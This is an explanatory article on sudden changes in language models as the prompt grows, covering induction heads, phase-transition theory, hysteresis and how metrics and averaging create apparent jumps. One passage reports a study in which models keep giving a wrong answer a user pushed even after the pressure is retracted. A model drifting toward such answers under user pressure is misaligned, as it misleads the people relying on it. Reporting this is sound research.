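# Abrupt changes in language models' representations and behavior as the context grows

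## In-context learning and what is measured as the context grows

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. These probabilities depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are set during training and then stay fixed. As the text grows, the same network can begin to answer differently or to represent the same word differently inside its layers. Researchers have reported that some of these changes happen suddenly, once the text reaches a certain length.

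Models read text in tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The text that a model receives is its prompt, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. A prompt can contain worked examples of a task:

```
English to French
cheese → fromage
house → maison
dog →
```

A model that continues with "chien" is doing in-context learning, which means it performs a task specified in the prompt without any change to its weights. Each worked example is called a shot, so this is a two-shot prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They tested GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, on prompts with no examples, one example, and as many as would fit in its 2,048-token window, typically 10 to 100. Fine-tuning, the usual alternative at the time, changes the weights and typically needs thousands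 of labeled examples. GPT-3's performance improved as the number of examples rose, and larger models improved faster than smaller ones. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognizes one from training.

Researchers can also measure in-context learning without choosing a task. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, and on ordinary text it falls as the model reads further. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) compares the average loss at the 50th token with the average loss at the 500th. A gap of 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) means that the right token gets roughly one and a half times the probability at the 500th position that it gets at the 50th. Because this gap reflects everything the model does with context, a sudden change on one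 narrow task would barely affect it.

Context size, written N, can mean the number of tokens or the number of examples. The distinction matters when comparing thresholds, because one example may take up two tokens or two hundred.

### Layers, the residual stream and attention heads

The models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. GPT-3 has 96 layers. At every token position, the model keeps one vector, a list of numbers (12,288 in GPT-3) that starts out as a code for the token. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own and keeps whatever one layer adds available to all later layers unless one of them removes it.

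Attention heads are the components that move information from one position to another. A head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at the current position with the key at an earlier position gives a score, which determines how much the head draws from that earlier position. A softmax (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, which carry the information being moved, applies one more linear map, and adds the result to the stream at the current position.

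### One word pair through the induction circuit

Two attention heads in different layers can combine into a circuit that recalls what followed the current token earlier in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues illustrate it with the opening of the first Harry Potter book, in which "Mrs Dursley" appears early and "Mrs" then comes up again. Treating "Dursley" as a single token for simplicity, the circuit works like this:

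1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head attends one position back and copies "Mrs" into the stream. The vector at that position now encodes both the token "Dursley" and the fact that "Mrs" came before it.
2. Much later the model reaches another "Mrs". In a higher layer, an induction head computes its query from this token. It computes its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, so the key that matches "Mrs" sits at the position of "Dursley".
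3. The induction head puts most of its attention weight there, copies "Dursley" to the current position and so raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues explain that the keys are shifted by one token, so a search for "Mrs" finds whatever followed "Mrs". The procedure doesn't depend on which two tokens are involved, and it works on repeated strings of random tokens. It needs two layers because, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, "Dursley" and the second "Mrs" share no information until the first layer has run. They trained a two-layer transformer on lists of items and labels, and could read the rule directly from its weight matrices: attend to the previous position, attend to the token that this step retrieved, and output the result.

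Induction heads can also make a model's predictions worse. When "Mrs Potter" first appears in the same passage, after two occurrences of "Mrs Dursley", the model predicts the name less well once it has formed induction heads than it did before.

Researchers disagree about how much of in-context learning this circuit accounts for. Olsson and colleagues found that switching heads off in small models largely removed the benefit of context, but their evidence for large models was mostly correlational. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) extends the causal test to modern models. Without their induction heads, models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance at predicting synthetic token sequences, and a model of 3 billion parameters did much worse; removing the same number of other heads made little difference. That task is well suited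 to copying, however. On few-shot tasks, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports more damage from removing function-vector heads, which carry an encoding of the task. Removing induction heads did more damage to the gap between early and late loss, and the damage kept growing with position across a context of 4,096 tokens, while the effect of removing function-vector heads mostly leveled off. Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, still treat it as an open question whether induction circuits underlie all in-context learning. It seems safest to regard the circuit as one important mechanism that matters more as the context grows.

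### Activations as vectors, and what principal component analysis shows

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes a particular text, as opposed to its weights. At a given layer, the residual stream is a vector with the same number of coordinates at every position, and the same later layers read it at each one, so one can compare two positions by the distance or angle between their vectors. Individual coordinates mean little because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation preserves distances and angles.

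To track how a model represents a word as the prompt grows, researchers average the word's vectors over its recent occurrences. This average is called the word's class-mean representation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, averaged over the latest 50 tokens in Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B and found that the word representations can come to reflect the structure of a graph that the prompt implies.

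Sixteen words give sixteen points in a space of several thousand dimensions, which is too many to plot directly. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Plotting the points along the first two directions keeps as much of the spread as a flat picture can.

The directions in which a model's representations vary most may not be the ones the model uses, so a plot of the top principal components can miss what matters. In one experiment, Park and colleagues used the seven days of the week, which the model already arranges in a ring in their usual order, and gave it prompts in which the days were neighbors in a scrambled order. The first two components still showed the usual order, while the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Anyone who had plotted only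 the first two would have concluded that the prompt had changed nothing. Park and colleagues acknowledge the pitfalls of PCA and support their plots by directly measuring distances between neighboring words.

### Four variables that produce sudden changes

Reports of sudden change in language models concern at least four different variables and are easy to confuse because several of them measure in-context learning.

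Abrupt changes are best documented over training time. In the models that Olsson and colleagues followed through training, the gap between loss early and late in the context stayed below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion training tokens, reached roughly 0.4 by 5 billion and then remained there. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no comparable jump. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports that a small transformer's loss also dropped suddenly to almost zero as the induction circuit formed. Muşat and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that the training time needed to form an induction head grows with the square of the context length, but context length there is a property of the training data.

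In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied how many different problems a model must see in training before it can handle new ones. They trained transformers on prompts of up to 16 input-output pairs, each prompt generated by one hidden linear rule plus noise, and varied the number of distinct rules in the training data. They found a threshold between 2^14 and 2^15 rules (16,384 and 32,768). Below it, extra training data moved the model toward the best guess assuming the rule is one of those in the training set. Above it, extra data moved the model toward ridge regression, a standard method that estimates the rule from the examples in the prompt, so it can handle unseen rules.

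"Emergence" became a familiar word in the field through work on model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases in which small models score near chance and larger ones score well above it. On an arithmetic test with two examples in the prompt, GPT-3 models stayed near zero until 13 billion parameters, and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that critics have argued that the choice of metric creates such jumps.

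The variable here is context size at inference. In the graph experiments of Park, Lee and colleagues, for example, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B began to climb rapidly once the prompt held a critical amount of context. The model's weights stay fixed as the context grows, whereas a curve over training time, task diversity or model size compares different sets of weights. Because a transformer makes a prediction at every position, one pass over one long prompt traces the whole curve over context size. In the middle of a document or conversation, a model can suddenly begin to behave in a way it never did on short tests.

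The variables interact. In *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024) varied all four in small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of Markov chains (random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one). With enough chains in the training set, induction heads appeared after about 600 training steps. At a fixed point in training, error on unfamiliar chains dropped abruptly once the training set held about 2^6 chains. Changing only the context size also switched the model from one way of predicting to another, "at times" sharply. The model's method depended on the combination of variables, so a context threshold measured in one trained model may not hold for the same model at an earlier stage of training.

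### Changes in representation and changes in output

An experimenter can measure the vectors inside the model or the probabilities the model assigns to next tokens. The two need not change together, even though the model computes its output from the residual stream, because a vector with thousands of entries can hold information that no later layer uses. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, call a representation "inert" in a given context if it plays no causal role in the response, and "deployable" if it does. They gave four open-weight models sequences of words that followed a hidden layout. The word vectors took on that layout about equally well whether the sequence was in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, but the models reliably produced a valid next word only when it was in the reply.

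A model can also predict next words correctly without rearranging its word vectors, by copying what followed the current word earlier in the context. *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* makes this argument about the graph experiments. The experiment with scrambled weekdays comes close to an example. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order, but its vectors were still arranged mostly in the usual order of the week.

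Even when a model's representations and behavior both change, they can change at different context lengths. In the graph experiments, the vectors settled into their new arrangement shortly before accuracy began climbing rapidly. A reported token threshold is of little use unless the reader knows whether it refers to the representations or the behavior.

A report of an abrupt change raises two separate questions. The first is whether the change is sudden or only looks sudden on the scale chosen for the plot. The second is whether anyone could have predicted where it would happen before running the model on the long prompt. Water boils abruptly, but at a known temperature, while a gradual change can be centered on a point that no theory predicts. Wei and colleagues found a similar difference with model size. On six of their tasks, the loss was already improving in models too small to score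 above chance, but this did not let them predict the size at which the scores would jump.

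## Four kinds of change that are called abrupt

Physicists describe a sudden change with a control parameter, which they vary, and an order parameter, whose change they measure. For water, these could be temperature and density. For a language model reading a prompt, the control parameter is the context size N, and the order parameter m(N) could be the probability of a correct answer or the distance between two word representations.

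### Jumps, kinks and crossovers

Suppose for now that N could take any value, including fractions. At a jump, the curve breaks:

m(N) = a for N < N_c, and m(N) = b for N > N_c, with a ≠ b

The plot shows two pieces with a vertical gap between them at N_c. The pieces can slope, as long as they don't meet.

At a kink, the pieces meet but the slope changes:

m(N) = a + s₁(N − N_c) for N ≤ N_c, and a + s₂(N − N_c) for N ≥ N_c, with s₁ ≠ s₂

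If accuracy stays at 10% for the first 200 tokens and then rises one point every ten tokens, it has a kink at 200 tokens. The slope changes suddenly there, but the accuracy itself rises slowly.

A crossover is smooth everywhere. If m is the probability of one behavior as against a single alternative, a typical crossover has the S-shape of the logistic function:

m(N) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(N − N*)/w))

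The two behaviors are equally probable at the crossover point N*. The width w sets the steepness, and the probability of the new behavior rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4w. That is about nine examples when w = 2 examples and nearly nine hundred when w = 200. A crossover does not become a jump at any particular width.

Fitting two straight lines to a curve always produces a transition point, even when the curve is S-shaped. The choice of shape also affects how precisely one can claim to know the threshold. *Robust inference for threshold regression models* (2017) shows that a standard method for computing a confidence interval around a jump is not valid if the curve has a kink instead, and that the usual method for kinks fails for jumps.

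### Phase transitions exist only in the limit of infinite size

A function is analytic at a point if its Taylor series there reproduces the function nearby, so it is not analytic at a jump or a kink. In physics, a phase transition is a point where a system's large-scale properties stop being analytic in the control parameter. *Lattice QCD* (2014), an introduction to simulation methods in particle physics, notes that such points generically appear only in infinite volume. A finite system's properties come from the logarithm of a finite sum of smooth positive terms, one for each arrangement of its parts, and that logarithm is also smooth.

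At a first-order transition the order parameter jumps, as density does when water boils. At a continuous transition it grows from zero without a jump, often as (x − x_c)^β, where x is the control parameter and β is a positive constant. In the simplest theory β is 1/2, so the curve rises vertically from zero and then flattens. The correlation length, which is the distance over which parts of the system fluctuate together, grows without limit near a continuous transition but stays finite at a first-order one, as *Simulations in statistical physics and biology* explains.

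A simple case shows what a first-order transition looks like in a finite system. Take S parts that must all be in the same one of two states, and let each part contribute c(x − x_c) to the log-odds of the second state. The contributions add up:

P(second state) = 1 / (1 + exp(−cS(x − x_c)))

This is the crossover formula again, with width 1/(cS). Doubling the system size S halves the width, and only an infinite system has a true jump. Physicists call the smoothing in finite systems "finite-size rounding".

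One curve from one system therefore can't separate a rounded transition from an ordinary crossover. Finite-size scaling separates them by repeating the measurement at several sizes. Aoki, Endrődi and colleagues (2008), in *The order of the quantum chromodynamics transition predicted by the standard model*, applied it to the early universe, where quarks and gluons cooled into particles such as protons. They tracked the susceptibility, the strength of the system's response to a small push, which peaks near the transition temperature. The theory predicts the following as the volume V grows:

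| Kind of change | Height of the peak | Width of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| First-order transition | grows in proportion to V | shrinks in proportion to 1/V |
| Continuous transition | grows as some other power of V | shrinks |
| Crossover | levels off | levels off |

The largest volume in one set of simulations was eight times the smallest, so a first-order transition would have made the peak eight times higher. Aoki and colleagues saw no dependence on volume and concluded that the universe had gone through a crossover. In a simplified theory without light quarks, *Lattice QCD* shows the peak growing in proportion to volume, so the test can detect a first-order transition. *The QCD phase diagram for three-flavor Möbius domain-wall fermions* (2026) studies a related theory, in which the peak should grow as the third power of the lattice's side for a first-order transition and as the power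 1.966 for a continuous one. The peak it reports leveled off instead, which most likely means a crossover.

### What would have to grow in a language model

Language models are finite too. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) proves that if a transformer has finite depth and width and uses only standard smooth components, its output scores are analytic functions of its input vectors, so changing those vectors gradually can't produce a true jump or kink in the scores. The proof doesn't cover networks with sharp-cornered components such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), or networks that route each token to a few selected sub-networks. It also assumes a fixed prompt length, so it doesn't limit how much the scores can change when one more example is added.

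A claim that context produces a phase transition therefore has to specify what becomes infinite. Context size is already the control parameter, so the system size S must be something else, such as the width of the network or the number of words in the task. Researchers would have to measure the curve at several values of S and show that it narrows relative to its own location, at a predictable rate. For a continuous transition, the curves should satisfy

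m(N; S) ≈ S^(−β/ν) F((N/N_c − 1) S^(1/ν))

with one function F and one pair of exponents, β and ν, for all sizes. After rescaling, all the curves would then lie on top of each other. *Latent Object Permanence* (2026) writes down a formula of this type for language models, with the number of parameters as the size, but only as a hypothesis. One complication is that a bigger physical system obeys the same laws as a smaller one, whereas a bigger language model has different weights. A steeper curve in a larger model could simply reflect better training.

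Papers that use the language of phases often do not carry out this test. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, compared the geometry of the residual stream in 8 trained models and 156 untrained networks. They treat training as a phase transition, with the training step as the control parameter. Their two phases overlap in a band. They expect this band to narrow in deeper networks but have not shown that it does.

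Context length can also act as the system size. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) takes the context length n to infinity and finds a transition at a critical value of the factor that multiplies the attention scores. This critical value grows as log n. The result is a limit theorem, so it doesn't predict that a given model will change its behavior at any particular n. Some simplified models of learning from examples do have a provable first-order transition in the number of examples, and a later section works through one.

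### Bistability and hysteresis

A system is bistable if it can rest in either of two states at the same value of the control parameter. Consider a system that rolls downhill on the curve

f(m) = m⁴/4 − m²/2 − hm

where h is the control parameter. For h between about −0.385 and 0.385 the curve has two valleys, one at negative m and one at positive m. Starting in the negative valley and raising h, the system stays there until the valley disappears at 0.385, and then jumps to the other one. Lowering h again doesn't bring it back until −0.385. This dependence on the path is hysteresis.

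A language model with fixed weights computes its output probabilities from the prompt alone, so the same prompt always gives the same probabilities. Hysteresis can therefore appear only as an effect of the order of the prompt's contents. Suppose a prompt contains examples of rule A and rule B, and let x be the number of A examples minus the number of B examples. As A examples accumulate, the model switches from following B to following A at x = 20. If only x mattered, adding B examples would make the model switch back when x fell to 20 again. With hysteresis, the model keeps following A until x is much lower, perhaps −5.

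A model's need for many counterexamples does not establish this, because after 60 examples of A, it takes 40 of B just to bring A's lead back down to 20. *When Context Sticks* (Rød, Streit and colleagues, 2026) gave small transformers up to 20 examples of a linear function followed by up to 20 of a quadratic one, and also tested the reverse order. More examples before the switch led to larger errors after it, and examples of the new function gradually reduced them. Simple accumulation of evidence could produce the same pattern.

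Order effects don't establish bistability either. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) reports that ChatGPT tended to favor whichever conflicting evidence came first, while Llama2-7B leaned toward later evidence. A model that gives more weight to earlier text will still follow A when the balance has fallen back to 20, so it will trace a loop even without two stable states. A model that gives more weight to recent text will switch back early instead. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) measured the area of such loops in agents with an explicit mood variable. The area was zero when nothing carried over between turns, but a simple carry-over was enough to raise it to 4.36. A better test would keep the numbers of A and B examples fixed and rearrange them step by step, from all the A examples first to all the B examples first.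 If order only changes how much each example counts, the log-odds of A should shift gradually, whereas in a bistable model they would jump.

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) applies the word "hysteresis" to conversations in which a user repeatedly pushes a wrong answer and then withdraws it. The paper measures the gap, which is the probability of the wrong answer afterwards minus its probability in a clean context. Across 14 combinations of seven models and two sets of questions, a retraction restored clean behavior in only 2, while deleting the pressure restored it in all 14. In five combinations with large gaps, deleting the strongest message reduced the average gap from 0.462 to 0.408. Deleting the two strongest kinds of message reduced it to 0.278, and deleting all the pressure reduced it to 0.001.

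This looks more like lasting influence than hysteresis in the physical sense. A retraction adds new text but leaves the pressure in the prompt, where the model can still read it. Strong enough counter-evidence did counteract the pressure. Adding trusted evidence from the reference answers, with the pressure left in place, changed the average gap from 0.303 under an ordinary reset to −0.055. However, the prompts also contained the model's own earlier answers, and Shnaidman could not separate their effect from the user's. This feedback could plausibly cause real bistability, since each wrong answer becomes context for the next.

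### A smooth score behind a sudden output

Many systems always output the most probable token. Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, and each example adds 0.1 to the log-odds of the second, which reach zero at example 40. The second token's probability rises only from 47.5% at example 39 to 52.5% at example 41, but the output switches from the first token to the second.

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derive the switching step exactly for a single simplified attention head. The head generates tokens one at a time, choosing the token whose vector has the largest dot product with a weighted average of the vectors in the context. At first it produces a "good" token G. Each new G pulls the average toward G, and if B·G is larger than G·G, this raises the score of a "bad" token B faster than that of G. Setting the two scores equal gives

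n* = [Σ exp(Pᵢ·G) Pᵢ·(G − B)] / [exp(G·G) G·(B − G)] − g

The sum runs over the prompt tokens Pᵢ other than G, and g is the number of G tokens already in the prompt. The numerator is the prompt's initial advantage for G, and the denominator is how much each additional G reduces that advantage. In the paper's worked example, n* is 10.

Johnson and Huo describe the head's attention as suddenly snapping to B, but the scores only drift past each other until B first appears. The output jumps because the system picks the token with the highest score. If it instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, the chance of B would follow a crossover. Whether the change counts as a jump or a crossover therefore depends on whether the order parameter is the token picked or the probability of B.

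### A context size that takes only whole numbers

N counts tokens or examples, so experimenters can't approach N_c from either side in ever smaller steps. A smooth curve can pass through any list of values at whole numbers, so the strict definitions of jump and kink no longer apply. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) gives a later version of Johnson and Huo's formula that rounds n* up to the next whole number, so 9.2 and 9.9 both predict a switch at 10.

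Economists have the same problem with data that exist only for whole periods. They can't distinguish a literal jump from a steep continuous movement between two dates, as Kaddoura (2026) points out in *Estimating and Testing Kinks in Panel Data Models*. A workable substitute is to compare the differences m(N + 1) − m(N). At a jump, one difference is far larger than its neighbors. At a kink, the differences stay close to one value before N_c and another after it. In a crossover, they rise and fall over many steps.

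The spacing of the measurements matters just as much. Researchers who test only 16, 32, 64 and 128 examples can't distinguish a jump from a crossover that takes 40 examples, but they could if they tested every number in between. If each example is many tokens long, they can also measure partway through an example.

### Which changes give warning

A crossover leaves traces below its midpoint. For the logistic curve, the log-odds follow a straight line:

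log(m / (1 − m)) = (N − N*)/w

If the curve keeps this shape, two accurate measurements well below N* are enough to find both N* and w. At N* − 5w the probability is only 0.7%, so counting successes on 100 prompts would probably not reveal the rise, but measuring the probability directly would.

A jump or a kink can occur without any earlier sign in m, because the data below N_c fit a straight line that continues forever. Another quantity may still give warning. In Johnson and Huo's attention head, the output stays the same until it flips, but the gap between the two scores shrinks visibly beforehand.

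Near a continuous transition, systems typically recover more and more slowly from small disturbances. As *Early warning signals for critical transitions* (2011) describes, this slowing raises the variance of a series of measurements and makes successive values more alike. A first-order transition need not produce these signs, since a random disturbance can push a bistable system from one state to the other while both are still stable. *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus and Gelbaum, 2019) describes systems in which the valley around the current state becomes narrower and steeper before the shift, so the variance falls instead of rising. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that slowing down occurred in the collapse of honey bee colonies but did not give a useful warning.

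A language model's probabilities don't fluctuate while the prompt stays the same, so these signals have no direct counterpart. Researchers would have to look for similar signals in how much the probabilities vary between prompts of equal length, or in how much the output changes when they alter a single example.

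## How metrics, axes and averages create or hide a jump

Whether a curve looks abrupt depends partly on how researchers score the answers, which axis they choose and what they average over. The best-known argument on this point, from *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), concerns model size. Abilities such as arithmetic had seemed to appear suddenly, and at unpredictable sizes, in larger models. The paper concluded that in many cases the models had improved gradually and the choice of metric had made the improvement look like a jump.

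### The argument about model size

With P for the number of parameters, the argument has five steps:

1. As models grow, the loss per token falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law, (P/c)^α with α negative, but any smooth curve would do.
2. The probability p of the right token is exp(−loss), so it rises smoothly too.
3. Many tests award a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has L tokens and errors are independent, the chance of a point is p^L.
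4. Small models then succeed so rarely that a test of ordinary size may record no successes at all.
5. Only a few model sizes exist, so the plot has wide gaps, and a steep but gradual rise inside a gap looks like a jump.

For an answer of ten tokens, step 3 gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Chance that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
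| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |

The number of wrong tokens falls by one at each step, while the all-or-nothing score barely rises at first, and about 70% of its gain comes in the last step. On a test of 100 questions, a model in the top row would score zero about nine times out of ten.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors are not independent. If getting the first token right makes the others more likely to be right, the score is higher than p^L and the distortion is weaker. If the ten tokens are always right or wrong together, the score equals p and there is no distortion.

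Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones, with two worked examples in each prompt. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy seemed to jump as model size increased. The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

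"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examines BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and finds signs of emergence in at most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics. Over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence in a list compiled by hand by Jason Wei were measured with one of two metrics, exact match or a multiple-choice grade that gives a point only when the right option is the most probable one. The paper also produces a jump on purpose through its choice of metric. The error of some small image-reconstruction networks fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff rose sharply.

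A jump in a score is therefore weak evidence of a jump in the model, though Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not rule out real jumps.

### Thresholds that remain under continuous metrics

The main reply plots scores against training loss instead of model size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models, from 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with equal loss scored about equally on twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of math word problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed gradually.

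Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions with two continuous measures. The probability of the right option began to improve at the same threshold, but the Brier score had already been improving before it. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal probabilities (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better.

Schaeffer and colleagues had also switched to the Brier score, which made the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappear. Du and colleagues argue that the early improvement in this score is not learning. On four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly across the options, a model that always picks A with complete confidence gets an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. Neither model distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, so only scores below 0.75 count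 as progress. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), a commentary on the debate, reasonably concludes that how a metric relates to the task's baseline matters as much as whether the metric is continuous.

The curve that Du and colleagues describe has a kink, not a jump, at a loss of 2.2. They tried the continuous measures only on the exam questions, so exact-match scoring could still explain part of the threshold in the math problems. The 2.2 figure applies only to their own training text, because losses on different corpora are not comparable.

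Later work finds thresholds with other continuous measures. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) replaces exact match with the highest loss on any single token of the answer, which is continuous but still penalizes one bad token. Under this measure, models trained from different random seeds still formed two separate clusters. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same point in training. This agreement is harder to attribute to one metric, although measures taken from the same model outputs aren't independent. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models had to recall and continue a sequence from earlier in the prompt, and one recall ability appeared at a training loss of about 0.065 regardless of model size.

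*Relative-Based Scaling Law for Neural Language Models* (2025) supports the metric explanation but points out that an argument based on loss doesn't cover systems that always output the most probable token or choose only among the top few. The paper proposes a separate smooth law for those systems and derives the same S-shaped curves from it, with a sharper bend for longer answers.

The two sides are compatible, because a smooth p can produce an abrupt score, and a continuous score can improve smoothly while the model is still guessing. Neither result shows what happens on a task that nobody has measured both ways.

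### Which premises carry over to context size

The scoring step also applies to context length, because p^L depends on p in the same way whether p rises through extra parameters or extra examples. A study that grades long answers as right or wrong after 16, 32 and 64 examples is as exposed to this artifact as the early work on model size.

The sampling problems are easier to fix. Researchers can measure one model at every context size, and if its weights are public, they can compute the probability of the right answer directly.

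The premise that an underlying quantity changes smoothly needs new evidence. Loss falls smoothly with model size across many families of models, but this doesn't imply that a fixed model improves smoothly on a given task as it reads more examples. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) supports the premise for arithmetic, common-sense reasoning and translation. It fits the average scores of 12 Llama-2 models with a smooth, saturating function of context length and training compute. Scores improve most with the first few examples and little after that.

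In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found an S-shaped curve that p^L cannot explain, because each answer was a single word, yes or no. Their prompts held up to 128 examples of a persona answering questions, and they measured the answer's probability directly. A model in which the log-odds grow smoothly, as a power of the number of examples, fit the curve well. On that model, the suddenness comes from converting log-odds into probabilities. The steep part of the curve is still a real change, because probabilities determine how often a user sees the new behavior.

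There is some evidence that jumps can also occur without a grading rule. *Context Collapse* (2026) increases the number of examples one at a time from 1 to 30 in a six-layer model for five-dimensional problems. At 10 examples, the strength of the skew-symmetric part of a matrix inside the model jumps from nearly zero to about 0.4. It is unclear how far a result from such a tiny model applies to a large language model reading a longer prompt.

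A direct test would score the same outputs both ways over a range of context lengths, as Schaeffer and colleagues did over model sizes. No one seems to have run that experiment yet.

The probability of the right answer can rise sharply when a model has learned only the answer format. Suppose a prompt contains multiple-choice questions, and the model at first gives the letters A to D a combined probability of 4%, divided evenly. After several examples it has learned the format and gives them 96%, still divided evenly. The probability of the right letter has risen from 1% to 24%, a gain of 3.2 nats in log probability, but the model is no better at the questions. Dividing the probability of the right letter by the total for all four separates learning the format from learning the task. In this example, the result stays at 25%.

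Coarse measurements can also hide a change. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters a series of observations that gradually stopped fitting a simple rule. When asked to predict the next label, the models shifted toward a richer rule. When asked whether to pay for switching to the richer rule, they gave the same answer throughout, even when switching was best. An experimenter who recorded only the decisions would have concluded that the context had no effect.

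### A logarithmic axis

Take a task on which accuracy follows

m(N) = 1 − exp(−N/50)

where N is the number of examples. The curve is steepest at the very start, where each example adds about two percentage points, and it flattens steadily from then on. It has no threshold.

Researchers often plot the number of examples, N, on a logarithmic axis, where every doubling takes up the same distance. Going from 1 example to 2 adds 1.9 points, from 4 to 8 adds 7.1, from 32 to 64 adds 24.9, and from 128 to 256 adds 7.1. On this axis, the same curve looks flat, then steep, then flat again. Its slope is (N/50)exp(−N/50), which peaks at N = 50, so a reader could easily mistake 50 examples for a threshold. Bigelow and colleagues note that their curves would also look sudden if plotted against the logarithm of the number of examples.

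Real data can follow this formula closely. *Single-Position Intervention Fails* (2026) reports accuracies of 64.2%, 85.4%, 93.8%, 97.9% and 100% after 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 examples. The function 1 − exp(−N), which is the curve above with a scale of one example instead of fifty, comes within 1.5 percentage points of each value. A logarithmic axis shows no flat stretch for these data because the plot can't begin below one example. If the task had needed fifty times as many examples, the same kind of learning would have looked like a long plateau followed by a sudden rise.

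A logarithmic axis compresses late changes and stretches early ones. On an axis from 1 to 1,000 examples, a gradual change between 400 and 600 takes up 6% of the width, while the step from 1 to 2 takes up 10%. A true jump or kink remains one on both linear and logarithmic axes.

### Averages over prompts

Suppose each prompt switches completely from the old behavior to the new one at a single example, but the switch comes at different examples for different prompts. The mean after N examples is then the share of prompts that have already switched, so the shape of the mean curve depends only on how the switching points are spread. If they are spread evenly between 50 and 150 examples, the mean rises in a straight line over that range, even though each prompt switches abruptly.

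The values for individual prompts at the point where the mean is 0.5 distinguish the two cases. If half are near 0 and half near 1, each prompt switches sharply. If all are near 0.5, each prompt changes gradually.

Averaging can also hide sudden changes in animal and human learning. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces warnings about this to the 1930s, when the psychologist Krechevsky insisted on studying each animal individually. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites William Estes's later warning that infinitely many kinds of individual curves could produce the same mean curve, and applies it to tasks in which people discover a rule suddenly but at different times. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) examined 25,280 individual curves, each with 500 measurements of a person's performance on a cognitive task. Average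 curves in this field typically follow a smooth power law, but several connected power laws fit the individual curves significantly better than a single one, even after a penalty for the extra parameters.

Averaging can also create a break. In *Dominant hand, non-dominant hand, or both?*, trainees tied a surgical knot 69 times. Most individual curves fit a single phase of improvement, but the group averages fit two phases better. Mixing two kinds of prompts can produce the same kind of bend. If half of the prompts approach full accuracy on a scale of 5 examples and the other half on a scale of 100, the mean rises quickly to a little above one half and then rises slowly.

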